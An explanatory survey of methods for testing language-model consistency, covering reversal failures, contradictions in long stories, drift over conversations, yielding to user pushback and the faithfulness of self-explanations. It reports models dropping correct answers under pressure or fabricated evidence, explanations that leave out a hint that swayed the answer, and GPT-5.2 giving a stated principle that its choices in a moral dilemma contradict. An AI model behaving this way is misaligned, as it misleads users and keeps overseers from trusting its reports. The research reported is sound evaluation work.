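GPT-4 can reverse a fact when the fact is in the prompt, so failures to reverse facts don't seem to come mainly from difficulty understanding the relation. In a controlled experiment, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces these failures to the order of words in the training data and finds that training on both orders largely removes them.

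A model that learns to answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences, which raised reverse accuracy from nearly zero to between 16.7% and 100%, depending on the model and the facts. But when they never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for, reverse accuracy fell back to zero. The models' internal patterns for a fact and its reverse were also no closer than expected for two separate memories. The test covered only simple geometric connections, so it could have missed a more complicated one.

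### What the checks can miss

A tester cannot run every check. With 100 questions there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and most of them have no interesting connection. Paleka and colleagues had a model rate 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each kind of check. This avoided odd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, but left most combinations untested.

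A model that passes a random set of checks may still have serious inconsistencies, because rare failures are easy to miss. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, on 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change who is winning in these positions. The program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of cases. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

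A constraint can also depend on a false assumption. Fluri and colleagues assumed that the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower. But after Ben Johnson admitted to doping, officials annulled his record of 9.83 seconds, and Carl Lewis's 9.92 became the record. A forecaster who allowed for another annulment would be marked as inconsistent. Reversal has a similar problem, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, a rose is a flower, but not every flower is a rose.

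A model can also pass many checks with uninformative answers. If it gives every event a probability of 0.5, the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and every rewording gets the same answer. Such a model passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and not 0.5, and two others that combine probabilities in ways that 0.5 can't satisfy. This may partly explain why the conditional check predicted forecasting errors so well. Testers can catch this by including checks that a constant 0.5 fails and reporting how often the model answers near 0.5.

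### Whether contradictory answers reveal a belief

Jang and colleagues define consistency in terms of a model's beliefs, but contradictory answers make it unclear whether the model has any. It may have no settled belief and answer each question with whatever text is likely to follow it. Or it may have a belief that it fails to apply to some questions, as a person can know a name but be unable to recall it.

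Whether a model ought to be coherent at all is a philosophical question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) argues that the norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. It proposes measuring the strength of a model's beliefs from the probabilities the model gives to the next token. If a model has no beliefs, contradictory outputs are still a problem for its users, but they aren't irrational in the way contradictory beliefs would be. The "dog" and "mammal" results show why such a measure needs care, since a word can have a low probability because people rarely use it, not because the model treats the statement as false.

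The reversal experiments give some support to both views. The multiple-choice results suggest that the model fails to apply knowledge it has, because a model that recognises the right answer must have stored some connection between the two names. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results fit better with the model having separate memories than one belief it can use in either direction. These findings are compatible because a connection can be strong enough for recognition without being a single stored fact. Berglund and colleagues add that a model might have inferred the reverse fact and still not state it, because its training rewards predicting what people would write.

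A further test would be to show a model its two contradictory answers and ask which is right. If it chose the same answer under many wordings and then answered related questions accordingly, that would suggest it had a belief but failed to apply it when giving the other answer. If its choice kept changing with the wording, there would be little reason to attribute a settled belief to it. The result could easily differ between facts, so a model may have settled beliefs about some subjects and not others.

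## Contradictions and drift in long texts and conversations

Most of the tests so far put each question in a separate prompt, so one answer couldn't affect another. In a long text or conversation, everything the model has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. If $x_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $y_t$ is the model's reply, the model draws each reply from:

$$P(y_t \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t)$$

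A model's earlier answers in a conversation become part of its input, which makes agreement between answers harder to interpret. The model can repeat an earlier answer by copying it, even if it would answer differently in a new conversation. It can also build on a mistake. If a biography starts with the wrong birth year, every age given later may fit that year and be wrong too. Once the replies in two runs of a conversation differ, the runs no longer have the same input, so a tester has to repeat whole conversations and count each conversation, not each reply, as a separate piece of evidence.

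### Finding contradictions in one text

To measure contradictions within a text, a tester extracts its claims, pairs those about the same thing, tests each pair with a comparator such as an entailment classifier or judge model, and reports a rate. Here is a short biography of an invented novelist:

"Keller was born in Basel in 1950. An only child, she published her first novel in 1975. She was 22 when it appeared, and her sister Ruth drew the cover."

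A program might extract six claims: her birthplace, her birth year, that she was an only child, the year of the novel, her age when it appeared, and her sister's work on the cover. Only one of the 15 possible pairs is contradictory, because an only child has no sister. The dates are also impossible, since someone born in 1950 turned 25 in 1975, not 22. But no two of the three claims about dates conflict, so testing the claims in pairs misses this error. If the program had extracted "She was 22 in 1975" as a single claim, the test could have caught it.

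Longer texts have too many pairs of claims to test them all. A story with 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs, most of them unrelated. *LegalWiz* therefore filters the sentence pairs in a legal document before an entailment classifier labels them. A language model then reviews the pairs that the classifier labels as contradictions or labels with low confidence. This saves computation, but the language model never reviews a contradiction that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

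A tester could instead give a judge model the whole document and ask for a list of contradictions. *CLASH* (2026), which examines policy documents, cites evidence that models lose information in long inputs and tend to pick one side of a conflict without flagging it. It also cites a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. A detector that finds planted contradictions may miss accidental ones in model outputs.

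The judge also needs instructions on what to ignore, so that the score doesn't mix consistency with accuracy and style. The instructions in *TVIR* (2026), which tests model-written research reports, exclude factual errors that don't create a conflict within the report, and differences in terminology that don't lead to a direct contradiction about the same thing.

The rate can be a count per text, per claim or per 10,000 words. In the Keller example, the pairwise test finds one contradiction per text, involving two of the six claims. Counting pairs can exaggerate a single mistake. If a story gives a character blue eyes four times and brown eyes once, that one mistake produces four contradictory pairs.

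### An early measurement

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) asked four models to describe each of 30 subjects from Wikipedia three times. For each sentence in a description, they gave the model the text before it and asked it to write the sentence again, filling in one fact that had been left blank. One description gave the birth date of the computer scientist William T. Freeman as 15 August 1955, while the new sentence gave 1960. Both were wrong according to Wikipedia, which gives 1957.

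| Model | Sentences with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 19.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% |

These figures measure how often the model contradicted itself when it wrote the same part of the text twice, which is closer to repeat agreement. The new sentences never appeared in the descriptions, so the figures don't mean that one in six of GPT-4's sentences contradicted another sentence in the same text. GPT-4 and ChatGPT generated the first sentence at a temperature of 1 and the second at a temperature of 0, so some contradictions may reflect an unlikely first sample.

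The contradictions were still useful for finding errors. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, as in the Freeman example, both sentences were false. Removing only the sentence that looked less plausible would have left many errors in place, so Mündler and colleagues had a model remove the conflicting information altogether.

### Contradictions in long stories

In the more recent *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within finished texts. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A judge model, o4-mini, extracted passages likely to conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted the text behind each contradiction so that a person could check it. The table shows some of the results.

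| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long, so its error rate per word was about six times as high. This comparison may still favour GPT-4o, because its stories were far shorter than requested and so had fewer earlier details to contradict. Stronger models have since replaced all five models.

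Most errors involved the timeline or factual details, such as names and quantities. But the judge also checked for changes of tone and abandoned plot elements, which aren't strictly contradictions. In one example, a shy student suddenly boasts to her whole class, which may be an error or may be part of a story about her overcoming her shyness.

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length, which supports using a rate per 10,000 words, at least for stories of the length they tested. The rate is unreliable for novels. Wan and Chen (2026) tested stories of up to 100,000 words in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. With an early version of their writing system, the reported rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. A story five times as long therefore had only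 about 1.8 times as many reported contradictions. Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge missing more contradictions in longer texts, not to better writing.

Their solution is to score only the last 10,000 words or so. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages is in that final part. This keeps the amount of scored text about the same at every story length. The judge can still miss a conflict with a detail that may have appeared 90,000 words earlier. A score that stays level as stories get longer could mean that the writing remains consistent, or that the judge misses more of the distant conflicts.

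The choice of judge and instructions can affect the measured error rate more than the choice of model. One of Wan and Chen's measures, like Li and colleagues' released code, counts each of 19 types of error at most once per story. On stories of about the usual length, this measure found 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, 48 times the rate that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-5. The models alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so rates from the two studies shouldn't be compared.

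Wan and Chen also tested whether better record-keeping prevents contradictions. Their system writes one chapter at a time and maintains a list of each character's situation, past events and unresolved promises to the reader. It doesn't put earlier chapters in the prompt, but the model can look them up. In 10,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contradictions fell from 9.3 per 10,000 words when the model wrote the story in one go to 6.4 with the system. A model writing in one go already has all its earlier text in the input, so having the text available evidently isn't enough to prevent contradictions. However, the system also let the model plan the story in advance and correct earlier chapters, which may explain part of the reduction. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a simple running summary did slightly better than the list.

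### Measuring drift in a conversation

Drift is gradual change in what a model maintains without new evidence to justify it. To measure it, a tester chooses a set of $K$ questions and records the model's answers at the first turn. The tester asks the same questions at later turns and calculates the share of answers that still agree with the first ones:

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_{k,t} \text{ agrees with } a_{k,1}]$$

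Here $a_{k,t}$ is the answer to question $k$ at turn $t$. Plotting $A(t)$ shows how agreement changes as the conversation gets longer. A control conversation of equal length on a neutral subject shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

For example, a tester might ask ten yes-or-no questions about city transport, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. In the test conversation, the user then spends 30 turns praising cars without giving evidence, while in the control the user spends 30 turns talking about baking bread.

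| Answers matching the first turn | Turn 10 | Turn 20 | Turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about cars | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Conversation about bread | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 3 |

By turn 30, five of the ten answers have changed in the test conversation and two in the control, so the best estimate is that the talk about cars changed three. The two changes in the control could come from the length of the conversation or from random variation, and asking the ten questions again in new conversations would help separate these. Ten questions are also far too few, because even if the answers were independent, the difference of 30 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 40 points. With 200 questions, the margin would be about 9.

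It is best to ask the later questions in a copy of the conversation, as Luo and colleagues did in their guessing game, so that the questions don't affect what follows. The tester also has to decide whether the model should see its first answers. If it can, the test measures whether its later answers agree with them, and the model could do well simply by copying. To measure whether the conversation changes what the model would answer, the tester can collect the first answers in a separate copy.

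Checking only the last turn can hide changes along the way. A University of Arizona study of seven models found that some oscillated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call "reverberation", according to University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026). A model that answers yes, no, yes and no at four successive checks gives its first answer again at the third check but not at the fourth. Because answers can move back and forth rather than drift gradually in one direction, a tester should report how often the answer changed between checks as well as how far the last answer is from the first.

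### Drift in personas and agents

The same method applies to a persona, a character or role that a model is told to adopt, and to an agent, which uses tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps. Perrier and Bennett instructed a model to act as an agent with particular attributes and had it interact with a second model. They used embeddings to compare the agent's later descriptions of itself with its first, and the similarity fell over time. The agent's goals may have changed, or it may only have described them in different words.

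They also propose a persistence score for comparing an agent's descriptions of itself across several sessions. Leaving out a small term that prevents division by zero, it is equivalent to:

$$\text{persistence} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance from one description to the next}}{\text{largest distance between any two descriptions}}$$

The score compares each description with the next, so it can miss drift. If an agent moves in the same direction by ten equal steps, each step is a tenth of the largest distance, and the score is 0.9 however far the agent has moved. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions scores close to 0, because each small change equals the largest distance. Comparing every description with the first, on a fixed scale, avoids both problems.

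Their recovery score is easier to interpret because it measures the share of the distance from the original state that a correction removes. If a misleading prompt moves an agent's description 0.40 from the original and a correction reduces that distance to 0.10, the recovery is 75%. Another measure tests memory directly, for example by giving an agent the ID 2934 at the first step and asking for it at the fourth. Failing this test suggests that the agent lost information rather than changed its position.

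### Why an answer changes

If a model tells a user that the last train home leaves at 22:40 and later gives a different time, the change could have at least four causes.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The user pastes in a new timetable | Give the same timetable in a new conversation |
| Clarified question | The user explains that they are travelling on Sunday | Ask about Sunday in a new conversation |
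| Social pressure | The user writes "I don't think that's right" | Send a neutral message instead |
| Lost context | After 40 turns, the model uses the wrong station | Ask which station the user named |

If giving the model the timetable in a new conversation produces the same new answer, the timetable is enough to explain the change. If the answer changes only when the user objects, pressure is the more likely cause. A single message can combine several causes, for example when an annoyed user objects and also mentions that it's Sunday.

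To isolate the effect of pressure, a tester can copy a conversation after the model's first answer and continue each copy with a different message. In one copy, the tester asks the model to repeat its answer, which shows how often the answer changes without any challenge. In a second, the tester disagrees without giving an argument, and in a third, the tester supports the same disagreement with a false argument. If the first answer was wrong, the tester can use a fourth copy to give a sound argument for the right one. A reliable model should change its answer more often in response to the sound argument than to the other messages.

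The test needs both right and wrong first answers. The next table shows three hypothetical models that each start with 80% of their answers right and are then contradicted without any argument. The table assumes that every wrong answer that changes becomes right, as with yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 56% |
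| B | 5% | 40% | 84% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Model A changes its answers whether or not they are right, so it would look as good as model B in a test that challenged only wrong answers. Model C never corrects a mistake, yet it would look best in a test that challenged only right answers.

Even a disagreement with no argument can be weak evidence, because users probably dispute wrong answers more often than right ones. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, and users dispute 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, then after a dispute:

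$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{disputed}) = \frac{0.1p}{0.1p + 0.5(1-p)}$$

It is much harder to justify giving up an established fact at the first objection than giving up a guess. An answer with a 99% chance of being right before the dispute still has a 95% chance afterward, so the model should keep it. If the chance starts at 70%, it falls to 32%, and the model has good reason to reconsider.

### How often models give way

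A report by UNESCO and University College London, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, tested whether models stick to established facts when challenged. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers at least some of the time. Some even came to agree with plainly wrong statements, for example that something other than carbon dioxide is mainly responsible for global warming.

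Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. For example, a model that started with 90% accuracy and lost 33 points would have given up about 29% of its right answers at the first objection and about 37% in total.

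The fixed order of the challenges also makes it hard to compare their strength. Models saw fabricated evidence only if they had kept their answer through the earlier challenges, so the answers that were easiest to change had already changed. Starting some conversations with the fabricated evidence would allow a fairer comparison. Because the challenges targeted right answers, the drop in accuracy is strong evidence that models yield when they shouldn't, but it doesn't measure how often an objection helps them correct a mistake.

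Training on human feedback is one likely cause of models' deference, because it can reward agreeing with the user (United Nations University, *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*).

Pressure can also affect a model's first answer. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni compare a neutral question with a version that asserts a false answer with authority. Neither version follows an earlier answer, so lost context can't explain a difference between the responses. They also measure how the model's confidence shifts between the right answer and the false one, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right option falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the model still chooses it, but slightly stronger pressure might change the answer.

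The University of Arizona study tested how well seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, resisted false claims and corrected errors. When users repeated false statements during a conversation, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This fits the calculation above if the models were less certain of those facts, though the researchers attribute the difference to how much training data covers each topic.

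DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade with increasingly argumentative prompts, but University of Arizona News explains that this was mostly because it tended to give sarcastic answers, which the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. Its ranking therefore reflects the difficulty of judging its replies as much as how easily it gives way. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. This result is encouraging, but it is best read alongside how often the same second chance leads each model to abandon a right answer, because a model that reversed every answer on request would also score 100% on yes-or-no questions.

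## Testing whether explanations fit the model's behaviour

A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. A doctor could check whether the model gives compatible reasons for similar patients, whether age supports the prediction, and whether the prediction changes for a younger patient. These checks all compare the model's outputs with one another, so Pres and colleagues treat them as forms of consistency. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. Researchers disagree about how much consistency tests can reveal about it.

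### Explanations of similar cases

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for explanations that contradict each other. Their model read two sentences, labelled the pair as entailment, contradiction or neither, and wrote an explanation. It labelled a description of a man snowboarding in midair as entailing "A guy is outside in the snow", with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It labelled the same description as contradicting "The guy is outside", with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

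To find such pairs, a program wrote contradictory versions of each explanation, for example by deleting the word "not". A second model, trained to work backwards from explanations, generated an input that might lead to one of those versions. The program then ran the original model on that input and checked whether the new explanation matched a contradictory version word for word.

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers checked 100 of these and judged that 82 came from realistic inputs, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the examples. The search targeted failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often users would see a contradiction. It also missed any contradiction worded differently from those it was searching for. The researchers tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found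 none, so a casual check can miss them.

### Whether the explanation supports the answer

An explanation can also fail to support the answer it comes with, as when a model predicts heart disease because the patient is young and healthy. A judge model can catch such an obvious mismatch. But a good reason for an answer isn't necessarily why the model gave it, so researchers usually edit the explanation, as in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, or use the explanation to edit the input, and then see how the model responds.

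Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked models to name the one word that mattered most for their answer. For example, a model that labels "I hate waking up early" as negative might name "hate". The researchers blanked out that word, asked for the label again, and counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed. On short texts labelled for sentiment, explanations from the older Tulu-2 models were faithful only 12% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 14% with 13 billion.

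These rates look worse than they are, because removing one word often can't change the label. Doi and colleagues also blanked out each word in turn to find the one that most supported the label. In a sample of 1,000 texts, removing that word changed the label 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. A score of 12% is therefore better compared with about 34% than with 100%.

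A good explanation can also fail the test when a text contains two reasons that are each sufficient for the label. Removing "hate" from "I hate mornings and dread waking up" leaves "dread", so the label will probably stay negative even if "hate" contributed to it.

### Predicting the answer to a changed input

If an explanation states the model's real criteria, it should help someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. They gave a second model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer, and a counterfactual input, which is a version of the question with some details changed. The predictor guessed the first model's answer to the changed question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the share of correct guesses without explanations and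 $A_1$ the share with them, the score is:

$$\text{normalized simulatability gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. The gain is 0.06 and the largest possible gain is 0.20, so the score is 0.30. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 would score only 0.12, because the predictor had more errors to correct. A negative score means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

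Comparing accuracy with and without explanations is important because similar questions often get the same answer. A predictor that just repeated the original answer could be right most of the time, and a researcher without a baseline would attribute that accuracy to the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues used six collections of records, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and income, and one collection of moral dilemmas. They turned each record into a short description and paired it with a real record that differed in at most two details. Using real records avoids the medically impossible patients that invented changes can produce. They tested 18 models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each collection.

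Explanations helped the predictors for every model. The scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the raw gains in accuracy from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Scores also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and subject the explanations didn't help. Larger Qwen 3 models had higher scores, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

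Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. About 5% to 15% of explanations did so, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the changed detail was education or occupation, but not when it was sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues therefore suspect that explanations mislead mostly because models have trouble stating their criteria, not because they hide a social bias.

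The answers to one of the moral dilemmas do look more like the result of a hidden preference. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the same principle required the car to continue and kill the women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Its two choices fit a preference for sparing women better than the stated principle. Each model answered each question only once, so the reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

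The size of the gain also depends on who makes the predictions and how the questions change. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, though their confidence rose much more. The accuracy gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, or a normalized gain of only about 5%, and could be due to chance. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers produced the changed questions.

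Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation, about 15 points for a strong predictor and 31 for a weak one. Some of the weak predictor's gain may not reflect better understanding. Without explanations, it answered one type of question correctly only 40.5% of the time, less often than chance. The predictors first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so the score may be low because declining to guess counted as an error. If so, explanations could have raised the score just by making the predictor more willing to guess.

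### Why passing doesn't prove faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank point out that faithfulness concerns the process leading from input to answer, but these tests use only inputs and outputs, and different processes can produce the same outputs. A model could even use different parameters to produce its answers and its explanations. Passing a test therefore shows that the outputs are consistent with each other, but not that the explanation describes the process. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

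Suppose a model has memorised the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers, but explains each answer by describing how to add the digits and carry the one. Its explanations always agree with each other, support its answers, and correctly predict its answers to other such sums, so they would pass every test described so far. They would still be false, because the model recalls the sums from memory instead of calculating them.

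Faithful explanations can also contradict each other. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about one image. When asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes, "Because there is a dog in the image." When asked whether there is a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. Both explanations are faithful if the model made an error in processing the image, detecting the dog for the first question but missing it for the second. This qualifies the claim that consistency is necessary. A faithful explanation has to fit the process behind its own answer, but explanations of two different answers can conflict if the model reached those answers in different ways.

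Parcalabescu and Frank also ran several tests on the same 11 models, and the results varied widely. On one task, the share of explanations from Llama 2 7B that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 100% on some tests and 0% on others because its answers hardly changed in response to edits. It passed whenever a test required the answer to stay the same and failed whenever a test required it to change, so neither score is much evidence about its explanations.

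Later work has found similar disagreement. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* reports that two measures of faithfulness can select quite different explanations as the best. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to do well on one measure did not always improve its results on others. If the measures all captured faithfulness well, they should agree more closely.

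### Comparing what influences the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input influences the answer with how much it influences the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each token contributes to an output. A program hides different combinations of input tokens and records how the probability of the output changes. The Shapley value of token $j$, written $\phi_j$, is its average effect across these combinations, and it is negative if the token makes the output less likely. The program then converts the values into shares:

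$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

An explanation contains many tokens, so the program calculates these shares for each one and averages them. This gives one list of shares for the answer, $C(P)$, and another for the explanation, $C(E)$. The score is the cosine similarity between the lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{C(P) \cdot C(E)}{\lVert C(P) \rVert \, \lVert C(E) \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the parts of the input have the same relative influence on both, and −1 means that their influence is exactly opposite. The table shows an invented example, with the input reduced to three details about a patient.

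| | Age | Chest pain | Sex | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Influence on explanation A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Influence on explanation B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.46 |

Real scores were much lower. On three of the tasks, the models' averages ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. Versions trained for chat mostly scored higher than the originals. On one task, for example, the chat version of Mistral 7B averaged 0.18, while the original averaged −0.08. But GPT-2 had the highest average of all, which makes it doubtful that a high score indicates a good explanation.

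CC-SHAP gives a continuous score rather than a pass or fail, and its results vary little when the model writes a new explanation. It also doesn't require anyone to judge what the explanation means. However, it takes about four minutes per example, and hiding tokens can produce unnatural text, as can the edits that CC-SHAP is supposed to replace.

CC-SHAP is still partly open to the objection that led to it. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it also measures consistency, although they consider it a step closer to the model's inner workings. A model can rely on the same words when it answers and when it explains its answer, but use them differently. For example, a patient's age might raise the predicted risk in the answer while the explanation describes it as lowering the risk.

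Another problem is that CC-SHAP ignores what the explanation says. A model could falsely write "I did not consider the patient's age" and still get a high score if the age strongly influenced both its answer and that sentence.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) plants a known cause in the input and tests whether that cause affects the computation that produces the explanation. This is better evidence about the process, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful either, because a cause can affect an explanation that never mentions it.

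### Whether predictive value is enough

Mayne and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition makes good sense from a user's perspective. A loan applicant, for example, can't inspect the model's computation and mostly wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. If the explanation reliably answers that question, it may not matter to the applicant how the model did the calculation.

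This reply is convincing for cases like those in the test, but less so for new kinds of cases. Suppose a model rejects applicants because of their postcode but says it is because of their low income. If income and postcode nearly always go together, the explanation will predict most decisions. But it will wrongly predict that a rich applicant from a poor area is accepted, and that applicant may be the person most interested in the real reason. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning.

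Their data suggest that much of the explanations' predictive value doesn't depend on special access to the model's process. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
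| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues stress that models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, and they attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though those models had no access to the process behind the answer. Most of the gain could therefore come from a sensible account of why any capable model would give that answer. The remaining 5% to 12% is better evidence of faithfulness than the whole score.

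Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a related test. They trained two small models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A model trained on data about itself did no better than another model trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions after training, while Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations without training, so the two studies don't directly conflict. Still, an advantage of two to four points may not hold across models and tasks.

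### Variation between runs

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that faithfulness tests often treat a single run as conclusive. If a model predicts heart disease for one patient but not for a slightly younger one, the predictions may differ because of age or by chance. If it was chance, an explanation that doesn't mention age would fail the test unfairly.

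Mayne and colleagues measured how much random variation in answers limits the score for two of the models they tested. They collected many answers to each changed question and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. No predictor can do better on average, because the remaining variation is random. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal score was 77.8% and the measured score was 35.6%; for Gemma 3 27B, they were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore explains some of the shortfall from 100%, but most of it must have other causes.

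Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B have almost the same measured scores, but Qwen3-32B reached 46% of its ideal score and Gemma 3 27B only 38%. Dividing the measured score by the ideal score would make comparisons between models fairer, though it requires many more runs.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that models react to small changes in wording, a problem that repeating the same prompt doesn't address. Changing a detail in the input also changes its wording, so the answer may change because of the wording and not the detail. A tester could control for this by also rewording the original question without changing its meaning. If these rewordings change the answer as often as a younger age does, a changed answer is weak evidence that age matters.

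Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A tester can check for this by comparing answers collected with and without the request.

### Planted hints

A tester can avoid some of the uncertainty about what caused an answer by adding a possible cause to the prompt. In a planted-hint test, a model answers a question in its original form and again with a hint that favours one option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that chains of thought could consistently leave out a hint that had influenced the answer.

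Counting how often a model mentions the hint isn't enough, because a model that mentions every hint would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore uses two yes-or-no measurements for each question. Influence, $\mathcal{I}$, is 1 if the added detail changed the answer, and mention, $\mathcal{M}$, is 1 if the explanation refers to it. A measure called Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two:

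$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \text{Corr}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{M})$$

In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions with hints, and the hint changes 40 of the answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a hint that changed the answer | 30 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Mentions a hint that didn't | 6 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
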